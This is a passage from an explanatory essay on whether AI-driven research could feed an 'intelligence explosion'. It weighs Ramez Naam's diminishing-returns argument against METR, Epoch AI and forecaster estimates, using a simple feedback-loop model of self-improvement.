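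The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. A simple model shows what this means. Let the strength of the loop be the share of each gain in capability that comes back as a further gain:

total gain = first gain ÷ (1 − strength)

The loop sustains itself at a strength of 1, so Naam's estimate puts the present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. At that strength, an improvement of 10 points would lead to another 1 or 2 points, then a fraction of a point, for an eventual total of 11.1 to 12.5. At a strength of 0.9, the same 10 points would grow to 100. At 1 or above, the gains would continue indefinitely.

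Naam argues that research has diminishing returns, because ideas get harder to find as a field advances and keeping up the same pace takes exponentially more resources. This would apply even to fully autonomous self-improvement, so the argument doesn't depend on agents being bad at research. Naam also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed.

Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, and METR's report has since made that claim much harder to defend. The wider argument is easier to defend. In the simple model above, a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI corresponds to a strength of about 0.41, which is at least twice Naam's figure but less than half of what the loop needs to sustain itself.

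This comparison is very rough because it ignores delays and assumes that the loop's strength stays the same. Lifland and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, since each extra point of capability has recently increased AI's contribution to research by more than the last. If that continues, a loop that is too weak today could become strong enough within a few generations of models. But its strength could level off or fall if Naam is right about diminishing returns.

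Epoch AI's result bears only on how much research work AI can do. Agents that can't invent techniques add less to research than agents that can, so an agent that matched SDPO would suggest that the self-improvement loop was getting stronger. Such a match would not show whether there were enough chips to test all the new ideas, or how quickly good ideas were running out.

Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and thinks the world couldn't handle that.
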